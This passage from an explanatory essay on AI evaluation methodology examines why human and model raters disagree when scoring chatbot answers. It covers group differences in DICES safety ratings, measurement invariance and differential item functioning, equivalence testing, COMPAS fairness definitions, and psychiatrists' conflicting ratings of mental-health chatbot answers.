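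In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Among the 104 raters who judged the conversation, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called it unsafe. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap, which is plausible. But they chose this conversation to illustrate the disagreement, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

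The data cleaning may have hidden other differences. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, repeated the same answer or took a strange amount of time, then inspected their ratings by hand and excluded 31 of them. Flagging people for disagreement is risky in a study of groups, because a careful rater with an uncommon view may look like a bad one.

### How much do individuals differ anyway?

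In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model to analyse five randomly selected raters and 100 randomly selected conversations from DICES-350. The raters' severity ranged over 2.49 logits, so the odds of choosing the more harmful of two neighbouring labels were about 12 times higher for the rater at one end of this range than for the rater at the other. All five had acceptable infit values, from 0.89 to 1.16, which suggests that each applied a fairly steady standard.

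Niu and colleagues interpret this spread as legitimate diversity in how people perceive harm. Their model doesn't include the raters' groups, though, so it can't show whether demographics contributed to the spread. The spread also implies that small groups can differ substantially by chance. A range of 2.49 logits among five people suggests a standard deviation of about 1. Even if group membership had no effect, the difference in average severity between two random groups of five would then have a standard error of nearly 0.7 logits, enough to roughly double the odds of a harmful label.

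*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports systematic differences between genders in how well people's ratings match those of AI judges. The raters were six women and six men, all graduate students. With so few raters in each group, one unusual rater can noticeably shift the group's average.

### Three chemistry groups

Experts from different institutions may also have different standards. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested SynthEx, an AI system that plans how to make complicated molecules. Ten chemists from three research groups rated 148 key steps, some by SynthEx and some from published human syntheses, without knowing the source of each. They scored each step from 1 to 5 for feasibility, strategic value, elegance and overall quality.

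Some groups gave higher scores than others whatever the source, so Armstrong and colleagues compared the two sources within each group. They used *Cliff's delta*, which is the chance that a random SynthEx step scores higher than a random published step, minus the chance that it scores lower. On strategic value, the results were:

| Research group | Delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory of Synthesis and Natural Products, Lausanne | −0.20 | −0.29 to −0.10 |
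| Njardarson Group, Arizona | +0.01 | −0.08 to +0.12 |
| Wipf Group, Pittsburgh | +0.02 | −0.19 to +0.24 |

The delta for all ten chemists was −0.14, a slight preference for the published steps. It stayed between −0.11 and −0.17 when the researchers removed any one chemist, but the group results suggest that the preference came mainly from Lausanne. The Lausanne and Arizona groups rated all 148 steps and the Pittsburgh group rated 95 of them, so different steps can't explain the difference between groups.

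There is only weak evidence that the Lausanne laboratory teaches its own idea of good strategy. The group intervals come from resampling ratings and treat the chemists as fixed, so they reflect how these chemists would rate similar steps, but other chemists from the same laboratories might differ. The individual chemists' deltas had a standard deviation of about 0.21. With that spread, the difference between two random groups of three would have a standard error of about 0.17, so a gap of 0.21 would not be surprising.

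Agreement on individual steps was also poor, with alphas of 0.13 to 0.24 across the four scales. The chemists may disagree because they belong to different schools of thought, but ten people are too few to distinguish this from individual taste.

### From a group difference to a group's perspective

Before the company attributes a difference to a group's perspective, it should check that the groups rated comparable items. In the first round of DICES-990, the mix of American and Indian raters varied between conversations. The organisers collected a second round with equal numbers from each country for every conversation. Without that balance, one country's raters could look stricter because they had received worse conversations. A group that happens to rate a wider range of items will also get a higher alpha, the measure of agreement within the group.

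Large data sets can contain very small groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed 4,554 social media comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. Raters from North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa agreed more with people from their own region than with outsiders, with indices of 1.22 to 1.36. Each of these regions had more than 500 raters, and the results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. People who gave their gender as "other" had one of the highest indices, 2.17, and the researchers recommend giving priority to recruiting non-binary raters. But only 41 people chose that option, and each person rated about 35 comments. If the comments were assigned at random, only about six pairs of those people rated the same ones.

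To decide which kinds of diversity matter most, the researchers compare the highest group index in each category, such as age or region. Small groups have the most erratic indices, so this method tends to select them even when their members have little in common.

Even when groups really differ, a person's group may be a poor predictor of their judgment. In the lynching conversation, nine of the 25 White raters sided with the Black majority, and seven of the 23 Black raters did not. Race accounts for only about 11% of the variance in whether these 48 people called it unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues describe demographics as a stand-in for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. A company that recruits one person from each group may therefore not get each group's majority view.

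### When should the panel change?

A group difference matters to the company if it changes what the company does. Suppose three randomly chosen raters vote on the lynching conversation. A majority will call it unsafe about 30% of the time if each rater has a 36% chance of doing so, and about 78% of the time if each has a 70% chance, so the verdict depends largely on who is on the panel. The company can check how common such cases are by calculating its safety scores separately for each hospital and counting the answers that pass at one but fail at the other.

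If many do, the company should repeat the comparison with new answers and other psychiatrists from the same hospitals. If one hospital's raters are again more severe, the company doesn't need new recruits. It can keep the same mix of hospitals for every answer or adjust the scores. If the hospitals rank the answers differently, the company should find out why before it changes the panel, because one hospital's raters may have misread the rubric. If both groups followed the rubric and still disagree, a panel from one hospital can't show what psychiatrists in general consider safe. The company then needs raters from both hospitals, in proportions that match the psychiatrists it wants to make claims about.

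Recruiting equal numbers of raters from each group will not make the groups' averages equally reliable. If we treat the alphas from DICES-350 as single-rater reliabilities, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that an average with a reliability of 0.80 would take about 15 raters for White men and about 51 for Asian women. If the company wants to report group averages separately, it should therefore recruit more raters from groups with low internal agreement.

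## Are different groups of people or items rated on the same scale?

Psychiatrists from different hospitals may agree closely and still rate some kinds of answers too harshly. Suppose the company's chatbot works in English and Spanish, and three bilingual psychiatrists rate 100 answers in each language. The English answers average 3.6 and the Spanish ones 3.0. The chatbot may be less safe in Spanish, or the psychiatrists may be stricter with Spanish text. The same question arises when teachers grade essays in different dialects or recruiters rate men and women.

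Comparing average ratings isn't enough to detect bias, because a difference between them may be real, and bias can also cancel out a real difference. If the Spanish answers were really 0.5 points safer and the psychiatrists rated them 0.5 points too low, the two averages would match.

Zhang and colleagues collected mock job interviews from 646 people, and trained raters scored each candidate's personality. After allowing for age, education and ethnicity, gender accounted for about 18% of the variance in the ratings of emotionality. It also accounted for 13% of the variance in the candidates' own questionnaires, so the raters may mostly have noticed a real difference. For openness to experience, gender accounted for 5.7% of the variance in the ratings and 1.8% in the questionnaires, which gives more reason to suspect bias. But the questionnaires aren't a sure measure of real differences, since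 people may describe themselves in the way others expect of their gender. Zhang and colleagues present these comparisons as an analysis of fairness, but comparing averages can't separate bias from real differences.

### Measurement invariance

The comparison the company needs is between English and Spanish answers that are equally safe. *Measurement invariance* holds if the ratings of such answers follow the same distribution:

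P(rating | safety, language) = P(rating | safety)

The vertical bar means "given". Among equally safe answers, the Spanish ones should get each score from 1 to 5 as often as the English ones. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews ways to check this condition. Ratings can still differ between languages, but only because answers in one language are safer. Psychometricians use the term *impact* for a real difference between groups in the construct, to distinguish it from a difference in how the instrument works.

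If the psychiatrists score several criteria, such as warmth and accuracy, researchers often model each score as:

score = intercept + loading × safety + error

The loading is how many points the score rises when safety rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected score of an answer whose safety is zero on the model's scale. Invariance then comes in levels, each of which includes the ones above it in this table:

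| Level | What is the same in both languages | What the company can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria reflect which construct | The general structure of the ratings |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly safety relates to other things, such as an answer's length |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average safety |
| Strict | The error variances | How precise the scores are |

*Scalar* invariance is the kind that matters for the 0.6-point gap. If warmth has the same loading in both languages but an intercept half a point lower in Spanish, equally safe answers will score half a point lower on warmth in Spanish. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025), a study of messages that encourage people to save resources, therefore requires scalar invariance before comparing groups' averages.

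These checks compare scores on several criteria, so the company can't run them if the psychiatrists give only one overall rating. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) examines which parts of the model researchers can still estimate from a single question.

### Criteria and raters that treat groups differently

Researchers can also look for individual criteria that work differently between groups. They call this difference *differential item functioning* (DIF), where "item" means a test question, not the thing rated. For the company, each criterion on the rubric counts as a question.

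Suppose the psychiatrists mark whether each answer is warm. Among English and Spanish answers with the same total on the rest of the rubric, the company finds that 60% of the English ones pass on warmth but only 40% of the Spanish ones do. The odds of passing are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in English and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 in Spanish, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. The DIF is *uniform* if this ratio is the same for safe and dangerous answers, and *non-uniform* if it changes with safety. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure estimates a single ratio across all totals, so it works best for uniform DIF. Logistic regression can detect both kinds.

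Perhaps the chatbot uses the formal Spanish word for "you", which some psychiatrists find cold. *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)* (2023), which checks a school test for differences between boys and girls, recommends rewriting any question with differential item functioning (DIF). Wallin and Huang are rightly more cautious and treat DIF as a reason to inspect a question, because the matching score may leave out part of the construct. If the chatbot gives worse advice about local crisis services in Spanish, and only one criterion covers this, that criterion will show DIF even though the psychiatrists are judging the advice accurately. Removing the criterion would then hide a real danger to Spanish-speaking users.

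*Differential rater functioning* is the same problem in a rater. It is an interaction between rater and group, meaning that a rater's severity depends on which group they are rating. In this example, all three psychiatrists rated all 200 answers:

| Psychiatrist | English average | Spanish average | Gap | Difference from the panel's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
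| B | 3.3 | 2.9 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| C | 3.7 | 2.7 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

B is half a point more severe than A in both languages, so the company can correct for B by adding a constant. No single constant can correct for C, who is almost as lenient as A in English but much more severe in Spanish. A many-facet Rasch model can account for this with a term for each combination of rater and group, added to the rater's overall severity.

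Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether nine language models rate hate speech against different groups on the same scale, using 5,990 comments aimed at 14 groups of people. A model's severity on comments about a group differed significantly from its overall severity in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, far more than chance would produce. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. For comments about Black people, the less capable models flagged hatred more readily and the more capable ones generally less readily.

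The comments' scores came from human ratings, so these figures show where the models differ from people. If the human raters missed some hatred of Muslims, a model that rated those comments correctly would show the same pattern as an oversensitive one.

### Ratings that share the bias

The three psychiatrists' averages can't show who is biased. If the Spanish answers are really 0.4 points less safe, C is too hard on Spanish. If they are 1.0 point less safe, C is right and the other two are too easy on it. If the languages are equally safe, all three are biased. Comparing each psychiatrist with the panel's average doesn't help, because that average includes any bias the psychiatrists share.

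DIF analysis is circular in the same way, since it matches answers on scores that may themselves be biased. Wallin and Huang show this with a test of five questions taken by two groups. Each figure below is how much easier a question is for one group than for equally able members of the other, in logits:

| | Questions 1 to 3 are unbiased | Question 5 is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
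| Question 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Question 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Question 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Question 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The group's average ability | As first estimated | 0.8 higher |

In one column, two questions favour the group, while in the other the group is more able and four questions work against it. Both columns predict exactly the same responses, so no amount of data from this test can show which is right. The data can still show differences between questions, because question 5 is 0.8 logits easier for the group, relative to question 1, in both columns.

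To go further, researchers have to assume something about which questions are unbiased. They can choose an *anchor*, a question they believe to be unbiased, and measure the others against it. If the anchor is biased, unbiased questions will look biased in the opposite direction. Or they can choose the solution with the least total DIF, which amounts to assuming that the median question is unbiased. This method gives the left-hand column here, but it fails when most questions favour the same group. Dropping suspicious questions one by one and matching on the rest works only if the rest are unbiased.

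*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) tested anchors on simulated answers to eight questions, four of which worked alike for both groups. Plain averages of all eight misstated the difference between the groups when the DIF was moderate or large, but a model that used the four sound questions as anchors recovered the true difference. This is good evidence that the method works when the anchors are sound. However, the researchers knew which questions were sound because they had created the data, and the company doesn't know which of its criteria are. If every psychiatrist marks Spanish answers down by the same amount on every criterion, the ratings will look exactly as they would if the Spanish answers were less safe.

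### Identical work under two names

An experiment can avoid this circularity by making the true difference between the groups zero. Raters judge identical work, and the researchers assign the group labels at random, so only the labels or chance can make the average ratings differ.

In a 2012 experiment of this kind, Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues sent 127 professors of biology, chemistry and physics an application for a job as a laboratory manager. The copies were identical except that the applicant was called John in some and Jennifer in the others. The professors rated John as more competent and more employable, and proposed an average salary of about $30,200 for him and $26,500 for her. Male and female professors showed the same bias, so comparing the two groups' ratings would not have revealed it.

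Each professor saw only one application, so the purpose of the study was hard to guess. But the whole study used a single application, and the researchers had deliberately made the applicant's abilities ambiguous. In 2015 Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci asked professors to compare strong hypothetical candidates for tenure-track jobs, and the professors preferred women by about two to one. The two results are compatible if raters' biases depend on the job or on how strong the candidates are. A company therefore has to run the experiment on its own raters, with items like those it will use.

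To check whether psychiatrists rate English and Spanish answers on the same scale, a study could have translators put each answer into the other language, then show each psychiatrist only one version. A second translator should check that the versions match, since translation may alter the tone. A teacher's reaction to dialect is harder to test, because rewriting an essay in another dialect may change what it argues. Having the teacher grade the same essay under two students' names avoids this problem but tests only the reaction to the names.

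### Unequal reliability

Suppose the psychiatrists' ratings have an ICC of 0.60 for English answers and 0.40 for Spanish ones. The company might conclude that its psychiatrists judge Spanish less carefully, but the variances could be as follows:

| Answers | True variance | Error variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 / 1.50 = 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 / 1.00 = 0.40 |

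The psychiatrists' ratings have equally large errors in both languages. The ICC is lower for Spanish only because the Spanish answers cover a narrower range, but this still makes the ranking of those answers less trustworthy.

Languages can also have equal ICCs but unequal error variances. If the true and error variances for Spanish were 1.80 and 1.20, the ICC would still be 0.60, but the error variance would be twice that for English. The company should therefore compare the error variances as well as the ICCs. The square root of the error variance is the *standard error of measurement*, the typical size of an error in rating points. The National Research Council considers it more useful than reliability for most purposes. In the table, it is √0.60 = 0.77 for both languages.

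Larger errors can harm a group even when they average out to zero. If ratings are treated as continuous, an answer with a true score of 3.5 has a 16% chance of reaching a pass mark of 4 when the standard error is 0.5, and a 31% chance when it is 1.0. Users of the less precisely rated language would therefore see more unsafe answers, even though the psychiatrists were neither harsher nor more lenient towards that language.

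### Racial bias in unreliable ratings of teachers

Bias is harder to detect when ratings are very noisy. For example, 63 trained raters rated mathematics lessons in Hardy's study. On the four aspects of teaching that Hardy concentrates on, such as how well the teacher explains things, lasting differences between teachers accounted for only 9% to 15% of the variance in ratings, even leaving out differences in raters' severity.

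To look for racial bias, Hardy used a *hierarchical rater model*, which separates a rater's bias from their inconsistency. The model supposes that each lesson has an ideal score on each aspect. The chance that a rater gives score *k* is proportional to:

exp(−(*k* − ideal score − bias)² / (2 × variability²))

A rater's bias moves their scores up or down, and their variability spreads the scores out. Hardy estimated each rater's bias separately for Black and White teachers. A rater is fair in this sense if their bias is the same for both groups.

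Suppose a lesson deserves a 2 on a three-point scale, and a rater has a variability of 0.7, no bias towards White teachers and a bias of −0.5 towards Black teachers. The rater gives the lesson a 3 about 21% of the time if the teacher is White, but only 6% of the time if the teacher is Black.

Hardy reports an average difference of −0.62 against Black teachers on a standardised scale, but doesn't make clear whether this covers the human raters, the AI raters or both. Raters based on a 2023 version of ChatGPT tended to be harsher on Black teachers for most aspects. Hardy found that individual human raters were biased on some aspects, but in both directions. Smaller language models that Hardy had trained on the human ratings were less biased overall than the people, except on one aspect, where they all rated Black teachers too low. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for that aspect had the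 top score, so the models had few examples of it to learn from.

The model still doesn't remove the circularity. It draws every teacher's ability from the same distribution, so if Black and White teachers' lessons differed on average, perhaps because they taught in different schools, some of that difference could look like rater bias. The ideal scores also come from the raters themselves, so a bias they all shared could look like a real difference. Hardy acknowledges that models trained on the ratings would inherit any such bias. The study is therefore better evidence that raters differ in how they treat the two groups than of how biased the ratings are overall.

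### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small or noisy study will miss most biases, so finding no statistically significant difference between groups doesn't show that ratings are fair, though researchers often treat it as if it did. In the interviews that Zhang and colleagues analysed, ethnicity had no significant effect on recruiters' ratings of job skills. But there were 467 White candidates and only 30 Asian ones. The 95% margin of error for the difference between groups of those sizes is about 0.37 standard deviations, so a sizeable bias could easily go unnoticed. The researchers merged the smallest ethnic groups, which makes the comparison more precise but could cancel out biases in opposite directions.

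Counts of significant results are also weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that personality ratings were less sensitive to demographics when the interview questions targeted particular traits. Only four of 16 tests were significant for ratings based on targeted questions, compared with 11 of 24 for ratings based on general questions. But the raters didn't score emotionality or openness from the targeted questions, and those traits had the largest gender differences. When only the four traits rated from both kinds of questions are compared, the count for general questions falls to six of 16.

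An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the company chooses a margin, the largest bias it could tolerate. It then tests whether the data rule out a larger bias in either direction. With the usual 5% error rate for each direction, the ratings pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the bias lies within the margin.

Suppose the company sets a margin of 0.2 points and uses translated pairs of answers. Score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.0, and English versions score 0.1 points higher on average.

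| Pairs | 95% interval for the bias | Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval for the bias | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.31 to 0.51 | No | −0.24 to 0.44 | Not shown |
| 400 | 0.002 to 0.198 | Yes | 0.02 to 0.18 | Yes |

An ordinary test would detect no significant bias by the psychiatrists in the small study, with 25 pairs, but would detect one in the large study, with 400, although the estimated bias is the same in both. The equivalence test gives more sensible results. It is inconclusive in the small study, and in the large one it shows that the bias is smaller than the company's limit.

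The company has to set the margin in advance so that it can't choose one its ratings happen to meet. It can base the margin on how many of its decisions a bias of that size would change. If the answers' scores follow a bell curve centred on the pass mark with a standard deviation of 0.8, a bias of 0.2 changes the verdict on about 10% of the answers. A company that finds this too many could choose a margin of 0.1, but it would then need about 860 pairs instead of about 215 to have an 80% chance of passing when there is no bias.

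Some checks of measurement invariance already use a limit. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* accepts metric or scalar invariance if none of three measures of model fit changes by more than 0.01. This is better than relying on a non-significant result, but a change in fit doesn't show how many points too low the company's Spanish ratings might be.

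### Which differences are unfair?

Measurement invariance is only one idea of fairness. The National Research Council lists four that appeared in a 1998 draft of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*: freedom from bias, equal treatment during the test, an equal opportunity to learn the material, and equal results. Testers broadly agree that tests should be unbiased and that people should be treated equally when taking them, but they generally reject the idea that every group must have the same pass rate. The 2014 edition of the *Standards* treats fairness as a matter of validity, including whether obstacles such as a disability or an unfamiliar language prevent people from showing what they know.

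An accurate score can still be used unfairly. If a school never taught one class the material, that class's low marks correctly reflect what the pupils know, but withholding their diplomas because of those marks would be unfair.

Anne Cleary proposed another definition of bias in 1968, based on prediction. A test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts worse outcomes than the group's members achieve. Cleary compared admission test scores with grades at three American colleges. At one of them, a single prediction line for all students overestimated Black students' grades, so by this definition the test was biased in their favour.

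Ratings can satisfy measurement invariance and still fail Cleary's test. Suppose recruiters rate two groups of job candidates without bias and with a reliability of 0.60 in each, but the groups' true averages are 3.5 and 3.0. A candidate with a rating of 4 has probably had some luck, so the best estimate of their ability lies between 4 and their group's average:

best estimate = 0.60 × rating + 0.40 × group average

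This gives 3.8 for a candidate from the higher-scoring group and 3.6 for one from the lower-scoring group. If job performance depends on ability, a single prediction line will overestimate the lower-scoring group's performance, even though the recruiters treated everyone alike. Cleary's test also requires a fair measure of the outcome. If managers share the recruiters' prejudice, biased interview ratings will predict the managers' biased performance reviews very well.

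The best-known such dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. ProPublica thought the tool unfair because it lacked *error-rate balance*, which requires each kind of mistake to be equally common in both groups. The developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS had *predictive parity*, since Black and white defendants with a high-risk label were equally likely to reoffend.

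Researchers then proved that an imperfect tool can't meet both requirements when the groups reoffend at different rates. Invented figures for two groups of 1,000 defendants show why:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled low risk | 40% | 40% |
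| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get one in Group 1 (40%) as in the other group (17%). Making these two rates equal would require changing one of the shares that are now equal.

The COMPAS dispute is the main example behind Jacobs and Wallach's complaint that disputes about values can look technical. Predictive parity requires a score to mean the same thing for everybody, and error-rate balance requires error rates to be equal across groups. Their argument is convincing for the choice between these two definitions of fairness, because both sides could accept the same figures and still disagree. But part of the dispute is about measurement. Both sides counted a new arrest as reoffending, so if police arrest Black people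 more readily for the same conduct, both sides' figures are distorted whichever definition is better.

The definitions differ mainly in which people they treat as comparable. In *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) call a system fair if benefits and harms follow the same distribution in every group, among people who are alike in the factors that can justify unequal treatment. Measurement invariance likewise requires ratings to follow the same distribution in every group, among people or items with the same level of the construct.

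An experiment can test whether psychiatrists score the same answer lower when it is in Spanish. In other cases, whether ratings are biased depends on how people define the construct. Low marks for an essay in dialect may be accurate if the school defines writing quality as command of standard English, but may be biased against the student if it defines writing quality as clear argument.

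## When experts disagree, is it error or a different understanding?

Experts in the same profession may also define a construct differently. Jafari and colleagues think this is why the three psychiatrists in their study disagreed about a chatbot's answers. They call the disagreement principled and doubt that longer training or discussion would remove it. But a faulty rubric or noise could have produced similar ratings, and each cause needs a different remedy.

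### Eight scales and three outlooks

The researchers wrote prompts in the voice of people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and ADHD, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each answer.

| Scale | ICC, single rating | Alpha | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
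|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (clarity about the chatbot's limits) | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
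| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is poor by Cicchetti's guidelines, and the psychiatrists' averages on boundaries differ by up to 1.69 points. To compare topics, the researchers measured how far each answer's three ratings were from their mean. The average distance was 0.60 points for answers about suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. They call suicide and self-harm the most disputed topics, although their figure for hallucinations is slightly higher than for suicide. They suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different amounts of risk. The ADHD answers may also have included fewer borderline cases.

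After the psychiatrists finished rating, the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to answers that passed. B cared most about whether the answer would lead a person to seek help, and saw a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the person close the chat. C stressed culture and how little a chatbot knows about its users, and wanted answers to include an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI. Jafari and colleagues consider all three outlooks legitimate, so they think settling the disputes would force someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy.

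### What the negative alpha shows

The psychiatrists' ratings on the boundaries scale tended to rise and fall together, though only weakly. The ICC is small but positive, with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.123. This contradicts Jafari and colleagues, who read the scale's alpha of −0.203 as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low.

A difference in severity alone can make alpha negative. Suppose A and B give all 360 answers a 4 and C gives them all a 2, so no rater marks any answer as better or worse than another. Two ratings of the same answer always come from different psychiatrists, and they differ 67% of the time. Two ratings drawn at random from all the data sometimes come from the same psychiatrist, so they differ only 44% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/0.44, or about −0.50.

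The real ratings for boundaries look similar. Jafari and colleagues point out that, of the answers A rated 4, C rated 96% as 2. But C rated 92% of all the answers as 2, so the first figure would have been high however A had rated them.

Severity explains only part of the disagreement. A rough calculation from the published averages and the ICC suggests that ignoring differences in severity would raise the reliability of a single rating of boundaries from 0.09 to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, which is still low. The psychiatrists also disagreed about particular answers, and without repeated ratings nobody can rule out noise as the cause. Jafari and colleagues list the lack of repeats among their limitations, yet they conclude that the disagreement is not measurement error, which their data can't support for the study as a whole.

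### A gap in the rubric

C's low ratings for boundaries are too consistent to be random error, but the rubric may explain them as much as C's philosophy does. An answer gets a 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. It gets a 4 if it states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. Many answers probably fit neither description, because they have no disclaimer but don't overstep and do recommend professional care. C seems to have rated these low because the disclaimer was missing, while A told the interviewer that an answer was fine if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Their values may have influenced how they rated such answers, but a better rubric would have covered them.

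On the two harm scales, the rubric gives a 5 to answers with no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C thought the answers *less* harmful than the other two did. Jafari and colleagues interpret the averages as if C saw the most harm, and cite this as evidence that C had a coherent outlook. C could coherently have found the answers harmless but cold. However, if C's outlook is compatible with both high and low ratings for harm, these ratings are not evidence for it.

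### Can people explain their own ratings?

The case for three philosophies therefore rests mainly on the interviews. The researchers held them after the rating ended and searched the transcripts for explanations of the statistical patterns. People are often wrong about why they judged as they did. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

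Wu tested something similar with ratings of AI. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained each choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as if it were the chosen one. People didn't notice the switch in 91% of these trials. One person had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

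The psychiatrists were in a better position to explain their ratings than Wu's volunteers, who were explaining single choices between unfamiliar texts. Somebody who has applied a rule to 360 answers can probably report it, and C's rule is specific enough to test. If C described it correctly, nearly all of the few answers that C rated above 2 should say that the chatbot is an AI, and the rest should not. Jafari and colleagues have published the answers and ratings, so anyone can check this.

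"Safety first" and "therapeutic engagement" are harder to test because they are vaguer. It would help if experts stated their outlook before they started rating, as Jafari and colleagues recommend. A company could then give each psychiatrist's statement to an outsider and ask them to predict the ratings of new answers. If the predictions from A's statement match A's ratings better than B's ratings, the statement probably describes a real difference between the two psychiatrists.

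Even accurate explanations would not show that these outlooks are schools of thought, because only one psychiatrist in the study represents each. C's ratings might reflect a cultural orientation, training in child psychiatry or a habit that no other psychiatrist shares. Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof and ask others to repeat it with more panels. It does prove that three qualified psychiatrists can agree poorly after a careful briefing, but it does not show whether they would still have disagreed with a better rubric.

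### Five sources of disagreement

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five reasons ratings go wrong, based on 132 publications and ten interviews with people who had worked on rating projects. The sources and most of the remedies in the table below are theirs.

| Source | What is wrong | Evidence that would identify it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | The rater fails catch items, or corrects the rating after rereading the rubric | Training and feedback, or removing the rater |
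| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the rating | Raters report different readings of a rule, and agree once somebody clarifies it | A clearer rubric |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | Raters choose "cannot rate", and agree once they have more context | A "cannot rate" option, or fuller items |
| Subjectivity | The rating depends on the rater's values or beliefs | Raters repeat their ratings, understand each other's reasons and still disagree | Separate constructs, or an explicit choice between standards |
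| Identity | The rater does not belong to the population whose judgements are wanted | Ratings differ from those of a sample of that population | A different panel |

Identity is the least familiar of these. If a company wants to know which answers patients find comforting, even a careful guess by a psychiatrist or an AI system is the wrong kind of data.

Misjudging why raters disagree can be expensive and unfair. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated low agreement as rater error and refused to pay large numbers of raters. Disagreement among so many raters more likely came from the instructions or the items, in which case new raters would have disagreed too.

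Harvey and colleagues suggest separating ambiguity from subjectivity by having people rate the same items again. This works if an unclear rule makes raters waver, but not if each rater settles on one reading and sticks to it, as C seems to have done with disclaimers. In that case, a consistent misreading looks the same as a consistent difference in values. Rewriting the rule is a better test. Suppose the new rubric deducts one point for a missing disclaimer. If A and C now agree, the old rubric was ambiguous. C may follow the new rule and still object that one point is too little, which is a dispute about values that the company must settle outside the rating exercise.

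The company could also split the scale in two. One scale would record whether the answer says it comes from an AI, which A and C could hardly dispute. The other would record whether the answer stays within a suitable role. The company would then decide how much a missing disclaimer should count when it combines the scales.

Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement may have arisen because they saw only one prompt and one answer, which can make the answer impossible to judge. B said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer, and that two raters may imagine different people. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found a related pattern in 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who decided whether chatbots' medical answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was unclear,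 13.4% where the uncertainty came from medicine itself, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

This suggests that giving raters more context would reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the judgements. Most of the variance, 81.8%, related to particular cases. It may reflect many different clinical philosophies or a lot of noise, and the two can't be separated because, as in Jafari's study, nobody judged the same case twice.

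### What a more detailed rubric can do

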